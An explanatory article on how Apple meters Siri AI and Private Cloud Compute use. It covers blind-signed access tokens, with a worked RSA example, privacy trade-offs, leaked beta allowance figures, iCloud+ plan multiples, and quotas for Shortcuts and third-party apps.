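1. The phone looks for a stored access token. If it has none, it contacts the Token Granting Service, which checks who the user is and how much of the allowance remains. The phone does not send the question.
2. The service returns a batch of tokens, usually five for a feature with a daily limit. The phone stores them.
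3. The phone encrypts the question so that only certain PCC servers, or nodes, can read it. It attaches one token outside the encrypted part.
4. The package travels through a relay, a server that another company runs, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. A gateway at the entrance to PCC checks that the token is genuine and passes the package on. It cannot read the question.
6. A node decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

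Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the encryption, the relay and the deletion. Dittmar and colleagues describe the gateway's check, drawing on Apple's technical documents. The batch of five and the check on the user's identity come from the beta, although the Token Granting Service is older than the limits.

Each request to the servers uses one token, and a single question can require several requests, so a user may get fewer questions a day than tokens.

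On the versions that Dittmar and colleagues tested, the device didn't show when it used a server and had no setting to keep everything local. The Mac proofread and rewrote text itself, but sent requests to summarise a text, or turn it into a list or table, to PCC. If Apple still divides the work that way and counts writing tools at all, a summary would use a token and a rewrite would not. But the division can change. The same tests found that image generation and photo clean-up ran on the device, and Apple now lists both among the features that need its servers.

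Apple has spread the information about a request over several machines:

| | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Token Granting Service | The user and the remaining allowance, according to pdfu | The question |
| Relay | The network address | The question and the token |
| Gateway | The token, and enough about the request to send it to the right model | The question, the user and the network address |
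| Node | The question and the personal data sent with it | The account and the network address |

The last row has an obvious weakness, since someone who asks for a summary of a letter with their own name and address at the top reveals their identity to the node. No token system can prevent that. To protect the content of a request, Apple relies on nodes that keep nothing after they answer.

### Signing a token without seeing it

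Apple runs both the Token Granting Service, which issues tokens, and the gateway, which collects them. If the tokens had ordinary serial numbers, Apple could record which user received each one and later work out who made which request. Tokens without numbers would protect users' privacy, but a user could copy one and keep making requests past the daily limit.

Blind signatures avoid this problem. The phone makes up the token's number, disguises it and sends it to the service, which signs the disguised number. The phone then removes the disguise, and the signature is still valid for the real number, which the service has never seen. When the token later reaches the gateway, Apple has no record to match it against.

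Apple writes in its description of PCC that every request carries a single-use credential based on "RSA Blind Signatures". IronCore Labs, a data security company, notes that Apple uses the same mechanism in Private Relay, its service for hiding people's web browsing. The full details are in Apple's Private Cloud Compute Security Guide, which, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, covers how PCC authenticates and routes requests, and in RFC 9474, the internet standard for RSA blind signatures.

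#### A worked example

The method can be worked through by hand with small numbers. It is based on the encryption system RSA, which needs three numbers, here n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The service publishes n and e but keeps d secret. All the arithmetic is "modulo 33", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33, so 40 becomes 7.

The service signs a number by raising it to the power 7 modulo 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 modulo 33 and seeing whether the result is the original number. This works because 3 × 7 = 21, and raising any number to the power 21 modulo 33 gives the same number.

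The phone wants a signature on token number 5.

1. **Blind.** The phone picks a random number, r = 2, and cubes it to get 8. It multiplies 5 by 8, which gives 40, or 7 modulo 33. It sends the 7 to the service.
2. **Sign.** The service raises 7 to the power 7. The result is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28. It sends back 28.
3. **Unblind.** The phone divides 28 by its random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the signature on 5.
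4. **Check.** The phone later presents the pair 5 and 14. The gateway cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The token is genuine.

The service has handled only 7 and 28, and the gateway only 5 and 14.

The division in step 3 works because the phone put its random number in as a cube. Signing raises that cube to the power 7, which makes 2 to the power 21, or simply 2 again. In symbols, for a token number m:

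(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (modulo n)

Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m.

Even if Apple recorded the 7, it could not work out that the token was number 5. Another phone with token number 2 and the random number 26 would also have sent 7. It would have received the same 28 and calculated a signature of 29, which is valid because 29 cubed leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. Twenty numbers below 33 share no factor with it, and for each of them exactly one random number leads to 7. Any of the twenty could therefore have been the token, and a faster computer would not help Apple choose between them.

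#### What real systems add

Anyone can break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using those factors to calculate the secret d. The token standard that Apple follows uses a 2,048-bit n, which has more than 600 digits, and no known method can factor it in a practical amount of time.

The toy version also makes forgery easy. A cheat can choose a signature, say 4, cube it to get 64, which is 31 modulo 33, and present token number 31 with signature 4. The token passes the check, although the service never signed anything. To prevent this, the specification has the device encode the token before blinding it. *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023), an IETF draft of what became RFC 9474, uses an encoding called RSA-PSS, which combines a scrambled digest of the message with a fixed structure. A cheat who works backwards from a signature will practically never get a number with that structure.

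Checking a token requires only the published numbers. The draft lists this as an advantage over schemes where every machine that checks a token must hold the secret key. Apple can keep the key at the Token Granting Service and let any number of gateways check tokens. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* specifies a complete system for issuing tokens with the same signatures. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, examined the tokens on a Mac and established that Apple built on this standard.

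A signature proves that Apple issued a token but not that the token is unused, so the gateway has to keep a record of every used token until it expires. Dittmar and colleagues found that the servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times before refusing it. This hardly mattered under the old, high limit but matters more if Apple sells tokens in small numbers, though an ordinary iPhone gives its owner no way to use one twice. After the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the system's checks. Their tests ended in March, so Apple may have tightened the checks since.

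### Does the Token Granting Service know the user?

According to IT之家's account of the beta, it does. The researchers who examined the system before the limits describe it differently.

In their account, a device first proves to an Identity Service that it is a real Apple device that may use PCC. This service can identify the user. It issues a pass that lasts several days, which Apple calls a Token Granting Token, and signs it blindly, without seeing its contents. The device then sends the pass through the relay to the Token Granting Service and receives its access tokens. The Token Granting Service can confirm that the device is eligible, but it doesn't receive a name or network address.

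Perhaps pdfu, or the sites that relayed the findings, merged the two services into one for simplicity. Apple may also have changed the design for features with daily limits, and the family allowance makes this quite likely. An anonymous pass is enough to count one device's tokens. But two family members' passes look unrelated, so a service that receives only passes cannot deduct both people's requests from one shared allowance unless some part of the system connects them.

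It would not need their names to do so. The Identity Service could, for instance, put the same random family number on both passes. IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024), a draft standard, addresses the general problem of limiting use by people who remain anonymous. It uses blind signatures to limit how many tokens each client gets for a given website in a fixed period.

The old design was also too loose for a paid product. Dittmar and colleagues obtained six passes in a row for the same account and device before Apple's servers stopped issuing them, and a limit attached to each pass does little to restrict use if one phone can hold six.

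Whichever account is right, the questions stay hidden from Apple, because a blind signature works just as well when the signer knows who is asking. But if the service knows the user, Apple can see which customer has drawn 15 tokens since morning, whereas with anonymous passes it could see only that some device had drawn them.

### Device, account and family pools

Pdfu found that the beta divides the allowance into device, account and family pools, and takes tokens from the device pool first. This agrees with press reports on family plans.

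The account pool is new, and published descriptions don't cover what it contains or whether the system uses it before the family pool. It presumably holds the increase for a subscriber who doesn't share a plan. If so, one person's devices would share a single increase, which Apple's table of plans doesn't specify.

Tokens stay on the device that fetched them, so the owner of an iPad cannot send its tokens to an iPhone that has run out. Apple moved tokens to better-protected storage after Zhou and colleagues showed that stolen ones could work on another Mac. It isn't clear whether Apple's servers now reject a token from the wrong device or whether the software provides no way to move one.

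#### Why five at a time?

Before Apple introduced the limits, Zhou and colleagues found that a Mac tried to keep about 50 tokens in reserve. A reserve that large would make no sense under the new limits, because it exceeds the free daily allowance pdfu found for any category.

The size of the batch matters because Apple appears to count tokens when it issues them, not when the device uses them. In the researchers' tests, a device that kept fetching tokens used up its allowance even if it threw them away. If the new system counts the same way, even unused tokens on a phone have already been deducted from the allowance.

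Fetching tokens in batches could cause problems for a family that shares a pool. Suppose five Siri tokens remain, and the father's phone fetches all five to ask a question that uses only one. If the mother asked Siri something an hour later, the pool would be empty, even though her husband's phone still held four unused tokens. With batches of 50, a single question could empty the pool. Batches of one would avoid the problem, but every request would then need its own visit to the Token Granting Service, which would take longer and be worse for privacy.

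Fetching tokens in batches might also create a small exception to the rule that unused requests do not carry over past midnight. An access token contains no expiry date but stops working when Apple retires the key that signed it, which happened after about 12 hours in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. If that is still the case, a phone that fetches five tokens at ten to midnight and uses one could use the other four the next morning, on top of the new day's allowance.

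#### The planned refund

Pdfu also found signs of a refund for requests that turn out to use few resources. According to IT之家, Apple plans to measure the resources each request uses and deduct less for simple ones, but the mechanism is not active yet.

The Token Granting Service has to deduct from a user's allowance before anyone knows how much work the question will need. A refund suits this system because it returns whatever the question didn't use.

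Crediting the right account when a request takes little computation is difficult, because the node that can measure the work has no access to the account, and the Token Granting Service, which does, has no information about the work. Apple has not explained how it would connect them. One way would be for the node to give the phone a blind-signed voucher, which the phone could submit with its next request for tokens. The voucher would show the service that an earlier request had taken little computation without revealing what was asked.

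Part of a less private method already exists. The device sends its longer-lived pass inside the encrypted part of each request, where the node can read it. Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple does this so it can act against abuse in future, and that it claims not to use the pass for this yet. The same route could carry information about how much computing each request uses, but that would link the usage to a particular pass.

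It could also help Apple enforce its rule against excessive use, which takes the complexity of requests into account. A service that only hands out tokens cannot measure how complex the requests are, but it could estimate this roughly from their size, since encryption hides a message's content but not its length. Apple's older limits seem to have taken size into account. Zhou and colleagues used up a Mac's daily allowance with one enormous prompt and put the ceiling at several million of the text tokens that language models process, whereas Dittmar and colleagues counted about 1,000 requests.

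### What the counting could reveal

Each category of feature has its own limit, so the Token Granting Service must deduct each token from the right one. To do that, it almost certainly needs data on which category the customer is using. It could have a record that someone received ten image tokens on Saturday night, but not what the pictures showed.

Most people would probably not mind the service knowing that they used Siri or photo editing. But if Apple gives each third-party app its own budget, the service might also see which app requested the tokens, and the name of a dating app or symptom checker reveals more than the word "images" does. If all third-party apps share one budget, the service needs to know only that one of them requested the tokens.

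The gateway must also be able to identify each token's category, or people could use their leftover image tokens on Siri. The simplest method would be to sign each category's tokens with a different key, though this is a guess, as neither Apple nor pdfu has described the method. Separate keys would reveal little extra, since the gateway has to send each request to a suitable model anyway. But they would divide users into smaller groups, and a blind signature hides a person only among the people who recently drew tokens from the same category. That group would include millions of people for Siri, but far fewer for a rarely used feature.

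#### Timing

Suppose a phone with no image tokens left fetches five at 3:00:10 a.m. and sends an image request one second later. The Token Granting Service could record the customer and the time of the fetch, and the gateway could record the time of the anonymous request. Anyone with both records can make a good guess about who sent the request if it is the only image request to arrive in that second, but if 1,000 arrive, the guess has no better than a one in a thousand chance of being right.

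Small batches make this slightly worse, because up to one request in five comes straight after a fetch when tokens arrive in batches of five, compared with one in 50 for batches of 50. The phone can weaken the connection by fetching new tokens before it runs out. Apple's software used to keep a store of 50 tokens, which suggests that it did this. The published accounts of the beta don't cover when the phone tops up its smaller store.

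Even a correct guess would connect a customer only to the limited information Apple collects about each request, not to the question itself. *Request Metadata Collection* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes Apple's privacy documentation, which lists this information as the approximate size of the request and the response, the features involved, and the time it took. Apple promises there that the information is "not identifiable or linked to your Apple Account". ConductAtlas captured that wording in July, before the limits, and Apple had issued a newer version by mid-October. The promise also concerns requests to PCC and does not clearly cover the Token Granting Service's own count, which must be linked to an account for customers to get what they paid for.

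#### Connecting one request to another

Dittmar and colleagues found another possible leak in the tokens themselves. In the worked example, the phone could choose any number for its token, but Apple's devices calculate the number from their longer-lived pass and a random value called a salt. Anyone who has the pass, the salt and the token can repeat the calculation to confirm that they belong together. They could do this for several requests and learn that the same device sent them all.

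Only the node that handles a request receives all three parts. A compromised node could recognise a returning device, but it would not learn the user's name unless the questions revealed it. The device would also have to reach the same node again, which is less likely because Apple spreads requests over many nodes. The researchers' own tests of the model's answers found no sign that it retained earlier requests.

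#### Apple's safeguards

The relay matters most here because a network address can identify a household, however good the tokens are. According to Zhou and colleagues, the relay's operators include Cloudflare and Fastly, two large internet companies. The arrangement protects users as long as Apple and the relay companies don't compare records.

Apple also tries to prevent anyone from routing a particular person's requests to a compromised node. The device encrypts each request for a small group of nodes, and the system that picks the group has no information about the user. An attacker who took over one node would get a random sample of users' requests but could not target a specific person, such as a politician.

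Since June, some of this work has taken place outside Apple's own buildings. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run its most demanding AI tasks on Google's cloud, under the same privacy requirements and with software it controls, but said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

Apple publishes the software that runs on its nodes, and a device will not send data to a node whose software is missing from the public record. Outsiders can use this record to look for a node that secretly stores questions. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) lists the public record, anonymous authorisation and hardware checks among the technical limits on what the service can do with people's data.

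Apple has promised to publish the software that runs on the nodes, but the counting happens elsewhere, and Zhou and colleagues note that Apple has not publicly documented how the Token Granting Service validates tokens. Researchers can therefore check much of what happens to a question, but they can't check how long Apple keeps records of when a customer fetched tokens. In June, Apple promised to update the Security Guide later in 2026, and that update would be a sensible place to publish the retention period.

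## How large is the free daily allowance?

On its November support page, which Viticci quotes, Apple calls the daily limit on Siri AI "generous" but gives no number. The only figures come from people who looked inside the test software.

On 26 November, the blogger pdfu reported that the second beta of iOS 27.3 gives each device 20 access tokens a day for Siri AI and 10 for the image tools. A 2 TB iCloud+ plan raises these limits to 100 and 50, according to IT之家. Since one question can use several tokens, 20 tokens usually cover fewer than 20 questions.

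Apple has not confirmed these numbers. Kowalski (2026) points out in *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20* that they come from one developer's reading of one beta, and that Apple has confirmed only the limits per device and the multiples for each plan.

### Could the figure change before release?

Pdfu found the numbers by searching the developer version of beta 2. They are better evidence than a rumour about Apple's plans because the software was already on testers' devices and other people could look for the same values. But companies use betas to try out settings, and Apple may still raise or lower the figure of 20.

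Apple could probably change the figure without a software update, because the Token Granting Service keeps the count on Apple's side. Apple's usage terms allow such a change at any time.

Articles from 1 and 2 December, just after beta 3 came out, still give the beta 2 figures and don't mention a change, though their writers may not have checked beta 3. The release candidate of 7 December should be a better guide to what customers will get, but the published figures come from beta 2.

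### From tokens to questions

In Pdfu's example, a request to find a bookshop that is open now used two tokens. Gizchina explains that Siri may have to plan a task, run a tool and then write an answer, and that each step can need its own call to the servers. For the bookshop request, Siri may have used one call to work out what to search for and the other to turn the results into an answer, but that is a guess.

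According to IT之家, a complex task uses two or three tokens. The free allowance would cover ten two-token questions like the one about the bookshop, or six three-token tasks. Apple's example of an advanced request, the text to Mark about when to leave for the party, probably uses at least three tokens because it requires both a search and a calculation.

Follow-up questions presumably use tokens too. Someone planning a weekend away might ask eight questions about hotels, trains, restaurants and opening hours in one conversation. At two tokens each, they would use 16 of the day's 20 tokens, leaving enough for two more questions.

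Some requests may use less of the allowance. An iPhone with Apple's strongest on-device model might handle part of a task itself, and the refund Apple is preparing for simple requests would make the allowance last longer once it is active.

It is harder to work out how many pictures the image allowance covers because the reports don't give an example. If each picture uses one request, a free user can make ten a day, and photo edits appear to count toward the same limit. People often make several versions of a picture before keeping one, so ten attempts might produce only two or three they like.

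The table below applies Apple's multiples to the leaked figures for a customer with one device. The paid figures are maximums because Apple promises only "up to" each multiple.

| Plan | Siri AI tokens a day | Questions at 2 tokens | Questions at 3 tokens | Image tokens a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 20 | 10 | 6 | 10 | pdfu |
| 200 GB | 40 | 20 | 13 | 20 | Extrapolated |
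| 2 TB | 100 | 50 | 33 | 50 | pdfu |
| 6 TB | 200 | 100 | 66 | 100 | Extrapolated |
| 12 TB | 400 | 200 | 133 | 200 | Extrapolated |

On these figures, the 200 GB plan adds up to ten two-token questions a day. They cost about one cent each if a subscriber uses all of them every day, or about seven cents each if the subscriber uses them only on Sundays.

### The fall from 320 to 20

At the beginning of December, several sites reported a steep cut to the daily limit. Version 27.2, the current public release, reportedly has a daily Siri AI limit of 320 on each device, while the 27.3 beta has a limit of 20 for people on the free or 50 GB plan. This is a fall of 93.75%. *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (AppleInsider, 2026) gives it as 93%, and *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) rounds it up. The daily image limit reportedly falls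 about 92%, from 120 to 10.

The sites disagree about who found the old figure of 320. Marteklas (2026), in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy*, credits a Reddit user who studied the system logs (the operating system's record of its own activity) of macOS 27.3 beta 2. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) credits pdfu, who recapped the limits on a personal website. Neither IT之家 nor Gizchina mentioned 320 when they described pdfu's post in November, so the figure probably came out a few days later.

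Pdfu and the Reddit user may be the same person, in which case everything here comes from a single source. If they are two people, they found the figure of 20 independently, one in the iPhone software and the other on a Mac, which makes it much more reliable.

#### Did anyone ever reach 320?

The old limit was reportedly the same for everyone, whatever their iCloud+ plan. Hardly anyone could have reached it by talking to Siri. If the 320 were tokens, they would cover 160 questions about bookshops, or one every six minutes through a 16-hour day. One of the Reddit users iMore quotes hadn't known there was a limit.

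The old figure looks more like a limit meant to prevent automated abuse, similar to the ceiling of about 1,000 requests a day that Dittmar and colleagues hit before Siri AI came out. For most people, the cut removes an allowance they never used. Someone who asks five two-token questions a day won't notice it, but someone who asks 30 will have to give up about 20 or pay for a higher allowance.

The figure also helps clarify Apple's ambiguous wording about what starts with 27.3. If it is right, the public version already has a limit, and the update makes it much lower and adds the option to pay for more.

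#### Requests or tokens?

Some of the reports confuse tokens with requests. Chawake wrote "20 tokens a day" in November, but in December described a fall from 320 "requests" to 20. iMore also writes "requests", and AppleInsider writes "queries". Readers could conclude that they will get 20 questions a day, but at the bookshop rate 20 tokens would cover only about 10.

Marteklas describes the old limit as 320 queries and the new one as 20 units, and warns that one complex query can use two or more units. If the old limit counted whole questions, the cut for complex questions would be from 320 to about ten, or 97%. More likely, both limits are measured in server requests, since Apple's devices already used a token for each request before the new limits, which would make the cut 93.75%.

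#### What subscribers lose

Marteklas also lists what each plan adds to the 20 tokens on each device. The 200 GB plan adds 20, the 2 TB plan 80, the 6 TB plan 180 and the 12 TB plan 380, all shared across the account and the family. With one device, the totals match the table above. This supports the extrapolated rows, unless the Reddit user also calculated these figures from Apple's multiples.

The 2 TB pool equals four standard allowances, so a family of four with one phone each would share up to 160 tokens a day.

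Most subscribers still get less than they got for free in 27.2. With one device, the allowance is 87.5% lower on the 200 GB plan, about 69% lower on the 2 TB plan and 37.5% lower on the 6 TB plan. Only the 12 TB plan, at $59.99 a month, gives more than the old free limit.

People with several devices lose more, because each device used to have its own allowance of 320. Marteklas gives the example of someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac on the 2 TB plan, whose daily total falls from 960 to 140. Even the 12 TB plan would give that person 440. AppleInsider says Apple is cutting the limits across the board, which is true except for people who pay for 12 TB and own only one compatible device.

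### The Macworld test

Gizchina reports that Mahmoud Itani of Macworld reached the limit on a 2 TB plan after a handful of fairly light tasks. A Hungarian summary of the article, iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), gives sending a message and checking the weather as examples. Itani shared the plan with family and used Siri on an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices. After Itani reached the limit, Siri switched to a less capable model that couldn't carry out complex tasks, much as Velasco had predicted.

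This is hard to reconcile with 100 tokens a day, which should cover about 50 two-token questions on one device with a 2 TB plan. Each extra device should come with its own 20 tokens, and Apple says that simple texts don't count. The Hungarian summary is not fully reliable, since it wrongly calls 2 TB the largest iCloud+ plan, but Gizchina also describes the tasks as light.

A fault in the beta could explain part of it. According to Marteklas, opening a new Siri conversation in this version uses at least one token, even if the user sends nothing, and this may be a bug. Someone who opened Siri 20 times for messages and forecasts could lose 20 tokens on requests that should have been free.

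That would still leave the 80 tokens the plan adds. Apple's servers may not have been applying the increase yet, as beta 2 was only three days old when the Hungarian summary appeared. Seven tasks at three tokens each would exhaust a free allowance of 20, which fits "a handful" far better than 100 does. Itani's relatives could also have used up the shared pool, though presumably only if they were running the beta too. Or Itani may have tested in a country where iCloud+ does not raise the limit.

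The most likely explanation seems to be a missing increase, perhaps made worse by the bug. The test is weak evidence of whether the 2 TB figure is right, but it shows that an ordinary user could reach the limit in beta 2. Itani's article came out a week before pdfu's post, so the leaked number can't have influenced its conclusion.

### Sixteen regions with separate budgets

According to Gizchina, Pdfu's allowances for individual features apply in 16 regions, including the US, Canada, Mexico, Australia, India and Japan. Devices elsewhere, such as in the UK, draw batches of tokens from a general pool.

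In the United States, someone who makes ten pictures in Image Playground should still have all 20 Siri tokens. In Britain, pictures and Siri questions would presumably share one allowance, so making pictures could leave less for Siri.

The size of the general pool is unknown, but it may be large. The arrangement resembles the system before the limits, when a Mac tried to keep about 50 tokens in reserve. If Apple has left these countries on the old system for now, British users might have far more than 20 free tokens a day, and being unable to buy the higher allowance would matter less to them.

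The UK has neither separate budgets for each category nor a paid increase. The two may be connected, since a plan can't multiply each category's allowance if the categories don't have separate allowances. But that can't be the whole explanation, because most of the world is neither among the 30 countries Apple excludes from the increase nor among the 16 regions with separate budgets. Apple may be adding regions gradually, or it may have another way to apply the multiples to a general pool.

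### Should Apple publish the number?

Gizchina accepts that Apple can charge for heavy use, since servers cost money, but thinks it unfair to hide the size of the daily limits. It also complains that Apple promoted Siri AI as a headline feature of iOS 27 and then required an iCloud upgrade for the full version.

Apple had faced a similar complaint earlier in the year over Creator Studio, its bundle of apps such as Final Cut Pro and Logic Pro. In *Apple Creator Studio users are hitting generative AI usage limits*, AppleInsider accused the company of burying the limits on the bundle's AI features while advertising "unlimited possibilities". To learn about the limits, customers had to find the support page or run into them.

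Apple has a reasonable case for not setting a fixed number. It wrote in September that limits may vary with the complexity of a request and the demand on its systems. If it promised a fixed allowance at all hours, it would have to build enough capacity for the busiest evening of the year, or promise less than it could give on most days. A limit stated in tokens would also mislead people, as the December headlines about "requests" suggest.

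The leaks so far show no sign that the limit changes with demand. The reported free allowance is 20 in both the iPhone and Mac betas. This is weak evidence, because a beta has few users and demand may never have been high enough to affect the limit.

Apple could also publish a guaranteed minimum and still give people more on days when demand is low. It could state the minimum in typical questions, such as "at least ten web searches", so that nobody had to learn about tokens. The old limit of 320 hardly needed publishing, because so few people could reach it. A limit of 20 is low enough to affect a purchase, and it's reasonable for someone deciding whether to pay $2.99 a month for up to twice as much to want to know how much they have now.

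### How users have reacted

Reactions that iMore collected from a Reddit discussion ranged from anger to indifference. One user called metered limits "so un-Apple", and another asked what they were paying extra for when they bought Apple's hardware. Several complained of slow answers or had gone back to the classic Siri, and one told Apple to "at least make your AI actually work" if it was going to limit use. Others said they mainly used Siri for timers and alarms, which don't count toward the limits, and one doubted that people used Siri often enough to run out. iMore notes that the discussion was not a representative survey.

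Gizchina expects 20 tokens to be enough for people who use Siri for alarms and music, but tight for anyone expecting the smarter assistant Apple promised. Viticci was not surprised by the limits, since other AI companies have them, but he found it funny to worry about running out of access to models he considers "quite bad" compared with the best available. Marteklas thinks Apple has given people an excellent reason to open a competitor's app, though her readers in Poland can't get Siri AI on their iPhones.

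## How do the limits affect Shortcuts and other companies' apps?

Two of the four categories Apple limits have little to do with Siri: the server models in Shortcuts, and outside developers' apps that send work to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The leaked free allowance for each is five access tokens a day, compared with 20 for Siri. Software can also use up tokens much faster than a person asking questions.

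### Cloud models in Shortcuts

A shortcut is a list of actions that runs when its owner taps a button, or automatically at a set time. Since 2025, the Use Model action has let people send a prompt to an AI model and pass the answer to the next action, as Apple's *What's new in Shortcuts for iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26* explains. For example, a shortcut could take the text of a recipe, have a model pick out the ingredients, and add them to a shopping list.

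The first version offered Apple's on-device model, its server model or ChatGPT. MacStories' *I Have Many Questions About Apple's Updated Foundation Models* noted at the time that Shortcuts users could access the server model but app developers could not, and that it was unclear whether Apple would restrict heavy use.

Shortcuts can now use two server models. Apple describes AFM Cloud as its "workhorse", built for speed and efficiency, and runs it on its own chips. AFM Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require other software, and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. In Apple's own tests, human graders' overall satisfaction was roughly 10% higher with Cloud Pro's text answers than with Cloud's, and Cloud Pro scored 14% better on maths. Few people would notice the difference in an email summary, but it might matter in a shortcut that checks a list of expenses.

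Cloud Pro is the only feature in Apple's November table that some users can't have at all. The table, which Hackett copied, gives it a separate row:

| Plan | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Free | Not available |
| 50 GB | Not available |
| 200 GB | Access |
| 2 TB | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6 TB | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | Up to 20 times the access |

These multiples must start from a different base than Siri's, which are multiples of the free allowance, because Cloud Pro has no free allowance. Apple presumably means five times what the 200 GB plan gives, though it hasn't published that amount either. If so, moving from 200 GB to 2 TB multiplies Cloud Pro use by up to five, but Siri use by only two and a half.

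In September, Apple listed Cloud Pro among the features that would have limits and did not restrict it to a particular plan. Free-plan users who have since built shortcuts that use Cloud Pro may have to switch them to AFM Cloud when iOS 27.3 arrives.

### Five tokens a day

According to IT之家, the cloud models in Shortcuts get five tokens a day, as do third-party apps, and a 2 TB plan raises both allowances to 25. The blogger pdfu found these allowances in the same beta as the Siri figure, and Apple has not confirmed them. HardverFokusz.hu's *Napi korlátot kap az Apple Intelligence és a Siri* (2026) adds that Cloud Pro is set to zero by default, which matches Apple's table.

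Based on Apple's multiples, a shared 200 GB plan adds at most five tokens in this category for the whole family. HardverFokusz.hu reports that family members use the shared allowance on a first come, first served basis. Because devices usually fetch five tokens at a time, the first phone that needs an extra token could take all of them.

#### An hourly mail summary

Suppose an automation runs at half past every hour and has AFM Cloud summarise new mail. The allowance resets around midnight, so the first run on each day's allowance is at 00:30. The table shows when the summaries would stop for a person with one device, assuming that the plan delivers its full multiple and nobody else uses the increase.

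| Plan | Tokens a day | First missed run, 1 token each | First missed run, 2 tokens each | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 5 | 05:30 | 02:30 | pdfu |
| 200 GB | 10 | 10:30 | 05:30 | Extrapolated |
| 2 TB | 25 | None | 12:30 | pdfu |
| 6 TB | 50 | None | None | Extrapolated |

On the free plan, the automation would use up the day's allowance overnight and then stop. The 2 TB plan would cover all 24 runs with one token left over, as long as each summary needed only one request.

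How long the allowance lasts depends as much on how the shortcut handles the mail as on the plan. A shortcut that puts all the new messages into one prompt probably uses one token per run. If it instead summarises each message separately and three arrive every hour, the free allowance runs out during the second run.

Five summaries a day, say every three hours from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., would fit within the free allowance. The owner could also choose the on-device model, which has no daily limit and can handle an ordinary hour's mail, but it has trouble with long threads because it can take in much less text at once.

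Switching automatically between the on-device and cloud models may be awkward. In *Shortcut - "Use Model" error handling?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user described a shortcut that has the on-device model write titles for notes. The action fails with an error when a note is too long, and the user asked how to make the shortcut try the cloud model instead. An automation that has run out of tokens would need to switch from the cloud model to the on-device one, or the 05:30 summary would probably not appear.

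### Who pays when an app uses Apple's servers?

Developers who add AI to an app usually pay a company such as OpenAI or Google for every request to its model. Apple doesn't charge them. In a video for developers from its June conference, Apple (2026) promised "no token costs to you, the developer". Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies normally bill for. Developers also don't have to set up accounts or passwords for the service, because the user's device and iCloud account handle that.

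Each request instead comes out of the user's daily allowance, and users who want more can upgrade to a larger iCloud+ plan. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, said in June that iCloud+ subscribers got no extra use in third-party apps. Apple's video and November support page contradict this. The support page lists these apps among the features that have higher limits on eligible plans.

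Apps don't get separate allowances. Apple says in the video that it counts requests against the user's iCloud account, and WWDC Notes' *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*, a summary of the video, says the quota is "not per-app". If someone uses a reading app to summarize five long articles at breakfast, there could be no allowance left for a language app they open for the first time at lunch.

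The June material describes one limit per person, whereas the November page describes a separate limit for each device. They could both be right, because according to the leak, the beta uses up the device's allowance before the account's or family's. Someone with an iPhone and a Mac would then have five free tokens for apps on each device. Siri questions should not reduce that number where each category has its own budget, but they might in countries with a general pool.

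### Which developers qualify?

Apple's *Accessing Private Cloud Compute* sets three conditions. The developer must belong to the App Store Small Business Program, which charges a lower commission to those who earn less than $1 million a year. None of the developer's apps may have reached two million first-time downloads, not counting test installations. Apple must also have approved the account for PCC.

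heise's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers* treated the download threshold as easier to meet than the rules of the Small Business Program, but a developer has to meet both. The paperwork can also get in the way. The developer who posted *Is Small Business Program enrollment (incl. banking/tax info) really required* works for a Japanese company that only wanted to test the model's accuracy, and Apple was asking it for a bank account and US tax forms.

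Apple counts downloads over an app's whole life, so one old success can block access for everything else its developer makes. Gruber quotes the developer Gui Rambo, whose ChibiStudio has passed two million downloads over more than ten years and earns almost nothing. In *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, another developer reported having 180,000 downloads in the past year but being denied access because of apps that sold well before 2015. An Apple engineer replied that the on-device model has no such restriction and suggested filing a feedback report.

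The threshold makes some sense as a rough guide to how much work an app might send to the servers. But lifetime downloads measure this poorly, because most people who installed an app in 2014 have since deleted it. Downloads over the past year would be a better measure.

Apple notifies developers who later cross the threshold or leave the programme, and they have six months to move to another model. In June, Apple offered no paid version. Gruber thought it should, and heise noted that Apple had not announced a price for larger developers.

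It is also unclear which model the apps get. heise reported that it was Cloud Pro, but Apple's developer pages describe only an unnamed large server model. If heise is right, a person on the free plan could use Cloud Pro through another company's app but not in Apple's Shortcuts. That would be odd, so AFM Cloud seems more likely.

### What happens in an app at the limit?

According to Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute*, an app can check whether the user is below the daily limit, close to it or over it, and can sometimes look up when the allowance resets. The documentation doesn't mention a count of remaining requests, so an app could not check in advance whether enough remain for a job that needs four.

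If the user has reached the limit, the next request fails with an error called "quotaLimitReached". Apple advises against showing this as a pop-up alert, because people would dismiss it, try again and get the same alert. It recommends disabling the button that makes the request and putting a short message under it, with a second button that opens the options for a higher limit. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Apple has excluded the iCloud+ increase for certain features in the European Union, so there may be no higher limit to offer there. Apple's sample code allows for this by showing the second button only if the system supplies a suggestion.

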